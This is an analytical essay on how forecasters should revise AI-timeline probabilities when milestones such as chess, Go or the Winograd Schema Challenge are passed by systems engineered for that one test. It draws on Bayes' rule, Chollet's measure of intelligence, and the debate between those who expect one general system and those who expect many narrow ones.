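# How forecasters should update on AI milestones reached through targeted engineering

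## What a milestone can tell a forecaster

An AI milestone is a named, checkable achievement that people have proposed as a sign of progress towards general AI. Examples include beating the world's best Go players and driving a car as well as a person does. Forecasters use milestones to revise their timelines, which are probability distributions over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters are usually most interested in when AI will reach the level of a general system, one that does many kinds of task without anyone rebuilding or retraining it for each.

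Engineers have often passed a milestone with a system they designed or tuned for that one test, and forecasters disagree about what such a pass shows. Some think it shows little about how near general AI is, while others think it shows a good deal about how general AI will come about.

### Why people name milestones in advance

In 2020, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a list of AI milestones in *MIT Technology Review*. He explained that October in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020) that he had grown tired of calling human-level AI distant and being told it could come in five years, when neither side could prove anything. He wanted signs that would show AI was closer than sceptics believed if they appeared, and would support the sceptics if they didn't. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air.

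Etzioni considered the most interesting canary to be a machine that formulates its own learning problems. In ordinary machine learning, people choose the problem, label the data and write the formula that scores the model's errors, and the machine does only the last step, finding regularities in the data. Self-driving cars were another canary, but he would count only human-level driving, not a limited service on easy roads. An AI doctor would have to interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues, not just read scans. He also proposed limited versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa had no answer, and a good answer requires working out whether "it" is the trophy or the carry-on.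 He left out the full Turing test because he thought a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence, so the warning would come too late.

A forecaster who names a sign beforehand gives up some freedom to explain it away afterwards. *Agreement on AGI canary signals* (2023) describes this commitment, in which the forecaster does not expect an event and agrees to think again if it happens, as a step towards making one's view of the future falsifiable. Go had this role for some people before DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commenter on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay about whether any event could give clear warning of advanced AI, recalled having Go on a list of things to expect before the end. AlphaGo's success made the commenter far more worried, but much less worried than many others the commenter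 had talked to, so naming the sign in advance had settled the direction of the update but not its size.

Many proposed milestones begin as complaints about existing systems. One reply to *What achievements have people claimed will be warning signs*, an online question prompted by Etzioni's list, suggests restating such complaints as milestones, so that "current methods cannot build causal models" becomes a sign to watch for. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) does this systematically. It takes the limitations that 25 experts named in interviews, restates them as milestones, and maps them with arrows from each milestone to those it would help unlock. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck that researchers have no other way around. One candidate was flexible memory, which Cremer and Whittlestone thought would unlock continual learning, among other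 things. They drew the map themselves to illustrate the method and called it far from definitive.

Their condition about other ways to reach a milestone applies directly to targeted engineering. If a team can reach a milestone without the capability it was supposed to require, reaching it is poor evidence of that capability. Etzioni left Go off his list for a similar reason, crediting AlphaGo's victory to its human designers. But the self-driving car on his list is open to the same objection, because a company could in principle reach human-level driving with a system that does nothing else.

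### Degrees of targeting

A targeted solution is a system that passes a milestone through design, data or tuning aimed at that milestone. Targeting comes in degrees, and the example of writing a book illustrates most of the range.

At one extreme is a program that can do only one task. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* gives the example of Racter, a text generator whose book *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* came out in 1984. Its 120 pages of stories, aphorisms, poems and imagined conversations met the bare description "a published work of fiction by an AI". But the essay describes the book as little more than a stunt, which attracted what interest it did because a computer had written it. Etzioni's interviewer, the philosopher John Etchemendy, made a similar complaint about the programs that had done well on the Turing test, whose designers had taught them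 to mislead the judge, for instance by changing the subject when they had no sensible answer.

General models that engineers have given extra training on the task are further along the scale, and general models inside a task-specific harness are further still. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a fixed procedure. For a novel, the harness might make the model write an outline, expand it through several levels of summary, look up earlier passages for consistency and then edit the draft in several passes. This procedure is useful only for books, although the model could do plenty of other work. Some harnesses are much cruder. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* mentions running a task 1,000 times and keeping the best result.

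At the other extreme, a general model writes a novel when asked, with no special procedure and no training aimed at novels. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, came close to this on smaller tasks. Etchemendy remarked in the Stanford HAI conversation that it did surprisingly well on some language benchmarks without fine-tuning (further training on the task in question).

A pass can be uninformative even if the system was not targeted at the test. GPT-4 was a general model, but the bar exam it passed was a poor proxy for practising law. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* attributes the pass to the model's exposure to a massive library of text, and lists skills for legal practice that it lacked, including memory and reliable extended reasoning. It can also be hard to judge how targeted a system was, since outsiders cannot tell how closely the training data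 resembled the test unless the developer publishes that data.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far a pass should move a forecaster depends on how much more probable it was if general AI is near than if it is far off. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this exact. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* gives the odds form for two hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E:

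posterior odds of A to B = (probability of E if A is true ÷ probability of E if B is true) × prior odds of A to B

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The fraction in the middle is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours A, a ratio below 1 favours B, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and the test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, so a positive result turns odds of 1:4 into odds of 3:4, or a 43% chance of illness. A clinic can measure those percentages on past patients, but an AI forecaster has no such records and has to estimate the likelihoods by judgement, so the numbers in the following example are illustrative.

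A hypothetical forecaster starts with a 20% probability (odds of 1:4) of *Near*, the hypothesis that a general system that can do most human intellectual work will arrive within ten years. The alternative, *Far*, is that it will not. The forecaster considers what may happen to some milestone over the next two years.

| Outcome within two years | Probability if Near | Probability if Far | Likelihood ratio | Probability of Near afterwards |
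|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general model with no special help passes | 40% | 5% | 8 | 67% |
| A targeted solution passes | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 23% |
| No system passes | 30% | 70% | 0.43 | 10% |

Suppose the forecaster hears only that an AI has passed. The probability of a pass by either route is 70% if Near is true and 30% if Far is true, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.3 and the probability of Near rises from 20% to 37%. Then a technical report shows that the system was a targeted solution. The likelihood ratio for all the evidence, including the pass, is now 1.2, so the probability of Near falls to 23%. If the report had described a general model with no special help, the ratio would have been 8 and the probability of Near would have been 67%.

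The route is therefore evidence in its own right. If Near is true, 30 of every 70 passes are targeted; if Far is true, 25 of every 30 are. Dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio of about 0.51, and multiplying the bare pass's ratio of 2.3 by 0.51 gives the 1.2 in the table. The bare pass's ratio is an average of the ratios for the two routes, 8 and 1.2, weighted by how often each route would account for a pass in a Far world (one time in six and five times in six). Anyone who updates on a headline that doesn't mention the route is therefore assuming how likely each route is, perhaps without noticing.

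A modest change to the assumptions reverses the direction of the update on a targeted pass. Some forecasters may think that in a Near world, general models would usually reach the milestone before anyone built a system specifically for it. On that view, the first two entries in the Near column might be 50% and 20% instead of 40% and 30%. The bare pass still has a ratio of 2.3, but the targeted pass now has a ratio of 0.8, so learning of it lowers the probability of Near from its starting point to 17%.

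Effective Altruism Concepts' *Bayes' rule* explains that a positive medical test is weak evidence when false positives are numerous relative to true ones. For a forecaster, a targeted pass in a Far world is a false positive. The bottom row of the table also matters, because a milestone that could have been reached but was not is evidence for Far. Etzioni wanted to infer from such unreached milestones, which he called canaries, that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. On these numbers, one unreached milestone halves the probability of Near, which is a substantial update but much smaller than his. Several would justify a larger update, provided they did not all depend on the same missing capability.

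The same reasoning can guide the choice of what to watch. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, which looks ahead from 2025, describes the slowest and fastest paths to general AI that its author finds defensible, then looks for observations that would distinguish them. In the slow scenario, models keep improving at bounded tasks with right and wrong answers, but the gains don't extend to other kinds of tasks. In the fast scenario, the same training methods also work on messy tasks with no clear answer. Further records on bounded tasks would fit both scenarios, so the essay gives more attention to transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that a system was not trained or built for.

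News of an achievement often comes out before these details do. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, while working with the company's model Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote the following week that superintelligence was arriving, and interprets his post as an implicit response to the announcement. Nobody had yet verified the proof. To choose a likelihood ratio, a forecaster would need to know whether the proof is correct and how much of the work was done by Claude rather than Alpöge.

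### Nearness and form

Near and Far are hypotheses about when general capability will arrive. A forecaster may also want to know whether it will take the form of a single system that gains most skills together or a growing collection of narrow solutions that collectively cover most of the work people do. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, since a collection of narrow solutions could take five or fifty years to accumulate.

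People easily confuse the two questions in public argument. In an exchange of open letters in 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that AI pessimists wrongly treat intelligence as one quantity that can grow without limit. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. Pinker's claim is about form, and it doesn't imply a date, because mechanisms with different strengths could still multiply quickly. Alexander's is mostly about where the trend leads, and it could hold even if every model on the way had uneven skills. In GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, Etzioni described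 such unevenness the same year in an AI agent that saves him an hour and a half on one request and produces garbage on a nearly identical one.

A single observation can have quite different likelihood ratios for how near general AI is and for whether most tasks require general ability. A small team that passes a milestone in a few months with inexpensive, common parts might have done so whether general AI was ten years away or forty, in which case the ratio for nearness is close to 1. But the same event may be much more probable if most tasks have narrow solutions that are easy to build than if most tasks require general ability first.

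On the low-evidence view, a targeted solution is weak evidence of how near general capability is, because people supplied much of what the task required and the system may not succeed at tasks where nobody has done that work.

On the many-solutions view, targeted solutions that take few resources show that capability tends to arrive as many narrow solutions together. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo observes that systems far less general than people expected have solved a number of the field's "grand challenges". People who hold the many-solutions view can infer from this that many of the remaining tasks will be solved in the same way.

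Both views can be partly right, because the low-evidence view is about how soon advanced AI will arrive and the many-solutions view is about what form it will take. After a milestone is reached through targeted engineering, a forecaster could barely change their timeline and still assign more probability to a future of many narrow systems.

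## The case that a targeted solution says little about general capability

According to the low-evidence view, people choose a task as a milestone because humans need general ability to do it. Engineers then build a machine that does the task another way, so the machine's success doesn't show that it has general ability.

### Chess

In 1973 Allen Newell, a computer scientist and cognitive psychologist, listed the abilities that people use in chess, including reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. François Chollet quotes the list in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to show that researchers then assumed a machine would need the same abilities to play well.

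In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using tree search. In this method, a program works through possible moves and the opponent's replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leaves it best placed against good play. Chollet writes that researchers then knew how to build a chess program, but that neither the program nor that knowledge was useful beyond similar board games.

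Newell was right that skill at chess indicates general ability in people. A strong human player had to learn the game, and someone who can do that can usually learn other difficult things. Deep Blue's skill came from its engineers, so its victory isn't evidence that it could learn anything else.

In the Stanford HAI interview, Etzioni recalled a case earlier than chess. The Logic Theorist was an early program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of mathematical logic. Only highly trained people could do that, so human-level intelligence seemed very close.

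### The designers' share of the work

Etzioni left Go off his list of canaries because the designers had done most of the work, and the same reason applied to poker and the video game Quake III. In the interview, he compared machine learning to feeding baby penguins, which aren't fishing when their parents catch the fish, chew it and put it in their mouths.

Etzioni's evidence was that researchers needed years of hard work to carry a success over from one narrow problem to the next. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself to play world-class Go in a few hours, but three years later it had hardly widened its range of tasks. Etzioni accepted that deep learning, the method behind these systems, was general, but each application still took a great deal of human effort.

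The objection can't rest only on help from others. Teachers choose a child's problems and correct the answers, but we still credit the child with what they later achieve. An educated person goes on to handle problems that no teacher prepared them for, so a forecaster who wants to know how general a system is should ask what it can do once its designers stop helping.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

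Chollet builds a definition of intelligence around that question. He separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks. The definition has four further terms:

- **Scope** is the set of tasks under consideration. Chollet doesn't think that intelligence has a meaning apart from some scope, and he recommends the tasks that human beings deal with.
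- **Priors** are the parts of a solution that the system contains before it begins to learn the task.
- **Experience** is the new and relevant information that the system receives while learning.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how far a solution that works in new situations must differ from the simplest one that would have worked in training.

He makes these terms exact with algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a program S, written H(S), is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and H(S|A) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when A is available as an input. Let S be the shortest adequate solution to a task, A the system before it starts learning, and T the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. Then:

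priors = (H(S) − H(S|A)) ÷ H(S)

generalization difficulty = H(S|T, A) ÷ H(S)

Both run from 0 to 1. Priors of 1 mean that the solution was inside the system from the start. A generalization difficulty of 0 means that the training solution and the original system together already supply everything the new situations require. Chollet calls this version "developer-aware" because A includes whatever knowledge the developers built in. In simplified form, each task then contributes the following to a system's intelligence:

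expected value of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The full measure weights each task by its value and averages over the tasks in scope. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, but one needed four times as much total prior knowledge and experience, that system gets a quarter of the other's score. Deep Blue's engineers built nearly the whole solution into it before it played a game, so its generalization difficulty was close to zero, and it would score close to zero however well it played.

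Developers can therefore "buy" skill, in Chollet's word, with either prior knowledge or data. His example of buying it with data is a large lookup table that stores an action for every situation seen so far and, in a new situation, returns the action for the most similar one. Given unlimited examples, it could master any video game without understanding it. He thought OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2, was a real case of skill bought with data. It had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

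Chollet concluded that mastering a single task with unlimited knowledge or data brings general AI no closer. He allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalize more strongly, but he said that high scores alone could not show that they did. In 2019 he thought deep learning could handle only new examples of familiar tasks. GPT-3's benchmark results the next year are hard to reconcile with that view, because nobody had fine-tuned it for those benchmarks, although it also relied on the kind of enormous training set he had in mind.

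Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is open to dispute, and he didn't claim it was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. The definition also poses a more practical problem for forecasters, because the hypothesis *Near* concerns a system that can do most human intellectual work, however inefficiently it learned to do so. A company might build such a system by engineering enough skill at enough tasks, and the system could still score poorly on Chollet's formula. His argument shows that a targeted pass is weak evidence of an ability to learn, which matters for timelines only to the extent that general AI depends on learning efficiently.

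### Proxies and degenerate solutions

Steve Newman, a software engineer, focuses on the choice of tests. He wrote the essay that the Racter and bar exam examples come from. A later version, *Toward Better AI Milestones*, describes two ways a milestone can fail.

A milestone can fail to show general capability because it is a proxy, an easily scored substitute for what people want to know about, as chess was for reasoning. Proxies are attractive because they have a closed domain, need little context and can be scored objectively, but these features also allow methods that don't work elsewhere. A milestone can also fail because the solution is degenerate, meaning that it meets the milestone's wording but misses its point. Racter's book was a degenerate solution, and so were early passes of the Turing test, which Newman attributes mainly to unqualified judges. Better wording or better judges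 would have excluded these cases, but not Deep Blue's win, which came under the ordinary rules of chess.

Newman's evidence is that, up to 2023, AI had often exceeded expectations on artificial tests while self-driving cars, a real-world task, had kept falling short. In *The AI Progress Paradox*, he also warns about counting the tests AI passes. When a tennis player wins the French Open and then three more major tournaments, people are impressed, but they don't ask whether the player will soon win the Tour de France. He thought the tests that language models were then passing were similarly alike. None needed background on a particular situation, and a qualified person could do each part in a few minutes without going back to revise. A forecaster who multiplied separate likelihood ratios for each of those passes would be counting much the same evidence several times.

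### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Chess is a specialised game that most people play badly. The Winograd Schema Challenge is harder for AI researchers to explain away, because it tested something nearly everyone does without effort, and its designers had tried to rule out shortcuts.

Hector Levesque, an AI researcher, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as an improvement on the Turing test. It consists of sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", they take it to mean the demonstrators. A program sees one sentence of such a pair, chosen at random, and has to say what the pronoun refers to. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as picking the most recently mentioned noun, is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores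 50% on average. The designers also excluded pairs that simple word associations could settle, such as one in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" is going "so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. It seemed that only a program with common sense could do well.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best got 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. In 2018, systems based on Google's language model BERT still did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer. Then, in May 2019, Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another group had reached 90.1%. People score about 95%. The successful systems were language models trained first on large amounts of general text and then fine-tuned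 on problems in the style of the challenge.

Some of the sentences were easier than intended. One group of researchers found that simple associations could settle 37 of the 273. That can't explain the result, because a program that solved those 37 and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and others attributed the result more broadly to lenient scoring, remaining flaws in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked in from the models' huge training sets. When they corrected for these, the models' performance fell significantly.

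Kocijan and colleagues, including two people who developed the Winograd Schema Challenge with Levesque, concluded that it was easy for people and easy to score but was not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that because people use knowledge of the world to resolve the pronouns in its sentences, a machine would have to do the same. A fine-tuned model might use the fact that small objects fit into large containers to resolve a pronoun but be unable to use it for anything else. The sentences also covered too little of common sense. Only one, for example, involved reasoning about what someone knows of another person's beliefs.

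The conclusion is well supported for the fine-tuned systems of 2019. It is less secure for language models in general because, as Kocijan and colleagues point out, Elazar's group did not examine models that had succeeded without such fine-tuning. The challenge also differs from chess in a way that matters to forecasters, because Deep Blue's method had few other uses, while these models learned from general text that was not aimed at Winograd sentences, and the same training prepared them for many other tasks.

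### Three sizes of update

People who hold the low-evidence view can draw three different conclusions from a targeted pass.

The most extreme version of this argument is that the forecaster should not update at all when a milestone is reached through targeted engineering. This requires a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and Chollet's claim that such milestones bring general AI no closer doesn't establish that. A milestone might contribute nothing to general AI and still be a sign of something that does, such as cheaper computing or a growing number of researchers. The conclusion does follow if the forecaster had already allowed for these things. Someone who had watched chess programs improve for years through faster search, and expected them to keep improving, would have learned little from Kasparov's defeat.

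A small update is appropriate when part of the solution is useful elsewhere, or when reaching the milestone reveals a trend the forecaster had underestimated. Kocijan and colleagues say that AlphaGo's combination of self-play and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) greatly influenced other research and helped make later progress in the negotiation game Diplomacy possible. The defeat of the Winograd challenge deserved a larger update than Deep Blue's victory because it relied largely on a method with many other uses.

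The third possibility is that a targeted solution makes general AI look further away. Newman argues in *The AI Progress Paradox* that people can't see the whole of some problems until they have solved part of them. Companies whose self-driving cars could already drive millions of miles found that pranksters could stop the cars by putting a traffic cone on the hood, and one car drove into wet concrete. Similarly, when a machine without general ability passes a test, we learn that the test covered only a small part of the problem.

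Suppose a forecaster gave Near a probability of 10% before programs started to improve at some test. Believing that the test measured general ability, the forecaster treated the rising scores as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, which by Bayes' rule raised the probability to 20%. If the programs turn out to have used a shortcut that would have worked equally well whether or not Near was true, the rising scores were never evidence for Near, and the probability should return to 10%.

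When a targeted solution shows that a test was a poor measure of general ability, only forecasters who had relied on that test have reason to lengthen their timelines. Someone who never saw chess as such a measure had no reason to lengthen theirs after Deep Blue's win in 1997. After several tests have turned out to be poor measures, forecasters should expect the same of the next one and give its rising scores less weight from the start, which leaves them less reason to lengthen their timelines when it too proves to be a poor measure.

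### Moving the goalposts

Critics of the low-evidence view object that no result could prove it wrong. A sceptic who gives every passed test a likelihood ratio of 1 will hold the same view however many tests AI systems pass. The AI historian Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, a chorus of critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Newman describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to need intelligence, someone else writes a program that passes it, and everyone then decides that the test didn't need intelligence, because they can see how the program works.

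Chollet replies that the critics McCorduck complained of had a point. Building a chess program takes intelligence, but that intelligence belongs to the researchers, and people who credit it to the program are confusing a process with its product. This explains why a sceptic can be right to discount a pass on a test. But it doesn't establish which passes the sceptic would accept, so defenders of the low-evidence view also need a rule that sceptics must state how much they would discount a pass before anyone achieves one.

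Several people warned early on that targeted engineering might be enough to solve the Winograd challenge. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, one of its developers, predicting that clever engineers would find brute-force tricks for this one kind of sentence without getting any closer to understanding language. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance. No program could do the task when Hofstadter and Hovy gave these warnings, so they were not reacting to a defeat.

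But a sceptic could give this sort of warning about any test and would usually be right, and the warning would not help anyone recognise the exception. Charles Ortiz's 2013 proposal was more useful because it specified what would count as success. He was among several researchers who wanted programs to explain their choice of referent. When researchers later built sets of problems with explanations, they found that models that chose the correct referent often could not give the correct explanation, or even pick it from a list.

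The rule is also too strict, because discounting a result after machines pass a test can be sound if it leads to a testable prediction. The challenge's developers had believed in their test and discounted the result only after machines passed it, which the rule would forbid. But their discount implied that the models would do worse when researchers removed the shortcuts, and Elazar's group found that they did.

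Newman's list of milestones shows how hard it is to specify fully which results to discount. For new theorems and scientific discoveries, he ruled out in advance any result from a special-purpose system such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He contrasted such systems with general ones like GPT-4, but he didn't say how to treat a general model with extra training in mathematics or an elaborate harness, and many disputes are about such models. He also excluded results that seem "fluky" for some other reason, which a determined sceptic could say of almost anything. But he did say that a run of theorems, discoveries or useful designs in a variety of fields would be strong evidence that AI had crossed an important threshold. Chollet committed himself too, by asking for tests whose tasks neither the system nor its developers had seen, with limits on prior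 knowledge and training data. He designed his ARC puzzles to meet those conditions.

A sceptic who discounts a milestone in advance must also discount the fact that it hasn't been reached yet. If a pass is equally likely whether general AI is near or far, then a failure is equally likely in both cases too, and neither result is evidence of how far off general AI is. Someone who thinks Deep Blue's victory showed nothing about general AI can't also say that the weakness of chess programs in 1973 showed that general AI was a long way off.

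## The case that cheap targeted solutions show how capability arrives

Deep Blue's victory showed that fast search was enough for chess, though it was weak evidence of general ability. On the many-solutions view, a narrow method may also be enough for much of the work people do. Engineers could then automate that work task by task, with or without a general system.

### An induction from solved challenges

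The argument has three steps. Narrow systems have done several things that seemed to need general intelligence, some of them at modest cost. The remaining tasks are probably similar, so narrow systems will do most of them too. Enough narrow systems together would then do most of what a general system would do.

In September 2021 Ngo argued in writing about the first two steps with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects general AI to arrive abruptly and to end in catastrophe. Ngo's "grand challenges" were chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding. He described the algorithm that solved chess as essentially useless for real-world tasks. He thought Go required more flexible learning methods, but that the programs that beat people at it were still nowhere near doing anything else, and he thought the same of the programs for the other three. He expected the pattern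 to continue until AI was better than people at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

Ngo's claim was about what AI would do before general AI arrived, not that narrow systems would add up to a general one. He thought that a model which memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them, so memorising gradually becomes general intelligence. A forecaster could accept his claim and still expect a single general system in the end.

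Four of his five cases are games with fixed rules and a clear winner, which a program can play against itself millions of times. The fifth, protein folding, is not a game, but researchers had a large public collection of known structures and an agreed way to score predictions. The induction is therefore well supported for tasks with plentiful data and clear scores. To extend it to managing a hospital ward, a forecaster needs some other reason to think the work consists of narrow parts.

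### Many small gains

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives a reason for this view that doesn't depend on AI milestones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he asks how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps, and says that most of it consists of many small improvements. The performance of the best locomotive of its day rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Similarly, the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of all citations.

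Hanson likewise thinks that most of the value in what workers, companies and nations know lies in specific tools, and little of it in the most general ones. He infers that a mind is intelligent mainly because it has many tools, none of them fully general. Discovering one component of intelligence would be a huge advance if there were ten, but a small one if there were 100,000. He suspects that people favour the low number because they think of intelligence as whatever made the mathematician John von Neumann exceptional.

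His evidence from citations is weaker than his evidence from locomotives. He says citations are about equally lumpy in every field, including mathematics, where a few core results are very powerful. Since the lumpiness of citations doesn't distinguish mathematics from other fields, it may not distinguish AI either.

Humans look like a counterexample, because a fairly small change from an ape-like ancestor brought a very wide range of skills. Hanson replies that the change let people accumulate culture, and that modest improvements in watching, copying and fine movement could have been enough. Ngo gives a similar explanation and adds that AI systems learn from human culture from the beginning, so they can't make the same leap later. In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky answered that complicated histories usually contain thresholds of some kind, and that AI's history will contain different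 ones. For example, people can enlarge an AI system or connect it to more of itself, which they can't do with a brain.

Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He compared the excitement over AlphaGo with the 1960s belief that a machine able to play chess could do anything, and said that experienced researchers could list the simplifying assumptions that had made Go easier. He therefore gave milestones little weight as signs that human-level AI was near, and he expected capability to come in many pieces. Progress since 2019 has made his estimate hard to defend. But his reasoning still shows that if capability requires many pieces, it will take a long time to arrive unless each piece takes little work to build.

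### Building breadth from narrow systems

Neither Ngo's list nor Hanson's data shows that narrow systems can do together what a general system does alone. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, tries to explain how they could. He uses the term "comprehensive AI services" for a growing collection of systems that each provide a service, such as translation or speech recognition. He expects the collection to widen until it covers nearly every task, including developing new services, and he argues that it would then amount to general intelligence.

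Drexler imagines tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region like a tile, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet. Software would describe both tasks and services as lists of numbers and send each task to the service with the most similar list. If a task fell into a gap, it would go to a slower system that trains new services on demand. A still slower and broader system behind that one would do AI research.

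His main evidence is the division of labour. Chemists, financial managers and engineers train and work separately because most of what each needs to know has little bearing on the others' work. He also describes a translation system in which one component passes fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks. These networks specialised during training without anyone assigning them specialities. But they trained together inside one system, so the example doesn't show that separately built systems would combine equally well.

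*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a similar "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, that general capability may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is general. In the paper's example, one agent takes on a financial report and delegates the parts. A second agent searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first then assembles the report, which none of the agents could have produced alone.

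Their argument is mostly economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if its price fell, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. Standard protocols let agents find and use each other's skills. They also argue that individual models have very uneven abilities, citing a finding that most could not complete software tasks longer than three hours. Later models can complete much longer ones, which weakens this part of the case but does not affect the argument from cost.

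Ngo is the only one of the four who argues from milestones. Drexler reasons from how people develop software and AI, and Tomašev's group from prices and specialisation. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo called Drexler's ideas important but doubted many of his conclusions.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson distinguishes his claim, which is about the size of each advance, from Drexler's, which is about the range of tasks one system performs. Either claim could be true without the other, because thousands of small improvements might go into one general system, and one large discovery might make thousands of narrow services possible. Evidence that progress comes in small steps therefore doesn't establish that the result will be a collection of narrow systems.

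### Why the cost matters

Any targeted solution shows that some task has a narrow solution, but only one that took few resources to build suggests that many narrow solutions will arrive before a general system does. If every task took a large laboratory ten years, a general system might well arrive first, with most tasks still unsolved. OpenAI Five, which required an enormous amount of training, is therefore weaker evidence for the many-solutions view than a system that one person assembles in a week from parts anyone can buy.

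Cost also determines which tasks are worth automating. A company won't spend $100 million to automate something that 300 people do, but it might well spend a week of an engineer's time on it.

O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, gives a rough idea of the total work involved. It describes American jobs in roughly 19,000 task statements, such as analysing the probable outcome of a legal case. Suppose each task takes six working days to automate, about as long as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt spent in 2024 on a system for solving Chollet's ARC puzzles. Automating them all would take 114,000 person-days, or about 500 person-years at 230 working days a year. A company with 5,000 engineers would finish in about five weeks.

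That is far too low to believe, and relaxing the assumptions one at a time shows what the many-solutions view depends on.

**Equal cost.** Most tasks might take six days while a few take vastly longer. In this illustration, each more difficult group takes 100 times as long per task as the one before:

| Share of tasks | Number of tasks | Person-days per task | Total person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
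| 90% | 17,100 | 6 | 450 |
| 9% | 1,710 | 600 | 4,460 |
| 1% | 190 | 60,000 | 49,570 |

The total is now about 54,500 person-years, 110 times the first estimate, and the hardest 190 tasks account for 91% of it. The same 5,000 engineers would finish 99% of the tasks in about a year and then spend another ten years on the rest. An average occupation has about 20 task statements, so if the hardest tasks were scattered at random, 18% of occupations would contain at least one.

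The first estimate treats each task as an independent project, but many of the task statements overlap. O\*NET groups them into about 2,000 work activities that recur across occupations, and automating each activity once, in six days, would take only about 50 person-years. Solutions can also share expensive parts. Greenblatt needed only six days because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o, the general model he used. Sharing reduces the work needed but makes the solutions less narrow. If one model provided most of the capability in all 19,000 solutions, the result would be close to a general system with 19,000 harnesses. Tasks can also share an obstacle. If a third of them required a system to remember months of dealings with a client, thousands of six-day projects would fail until someone developed that ability.

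A system that gets a step right 90% of the time may count as a success on a benchmark. In a job with ten such steps, where any error spoils the result, it would succeed 35% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 99% of the time. Suppose the six-day version is 90% reliable and each tenfold cut in errors triples the total work. Reaching 99.9% would then take 54 days per task, and the original estimate of 500 person-years would become about 4,500.

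The list of tasks is fixed, but jobs change, partly because of automation. If 5% of the tasks were replaced by new ones each year, and each new task took the average effort in the table, keeping up would occupy more than half of the 5,000 engineers. The list also leaves out things that nobody writes down because any competent worker does them, such as noticing that an instruction makes no sense.

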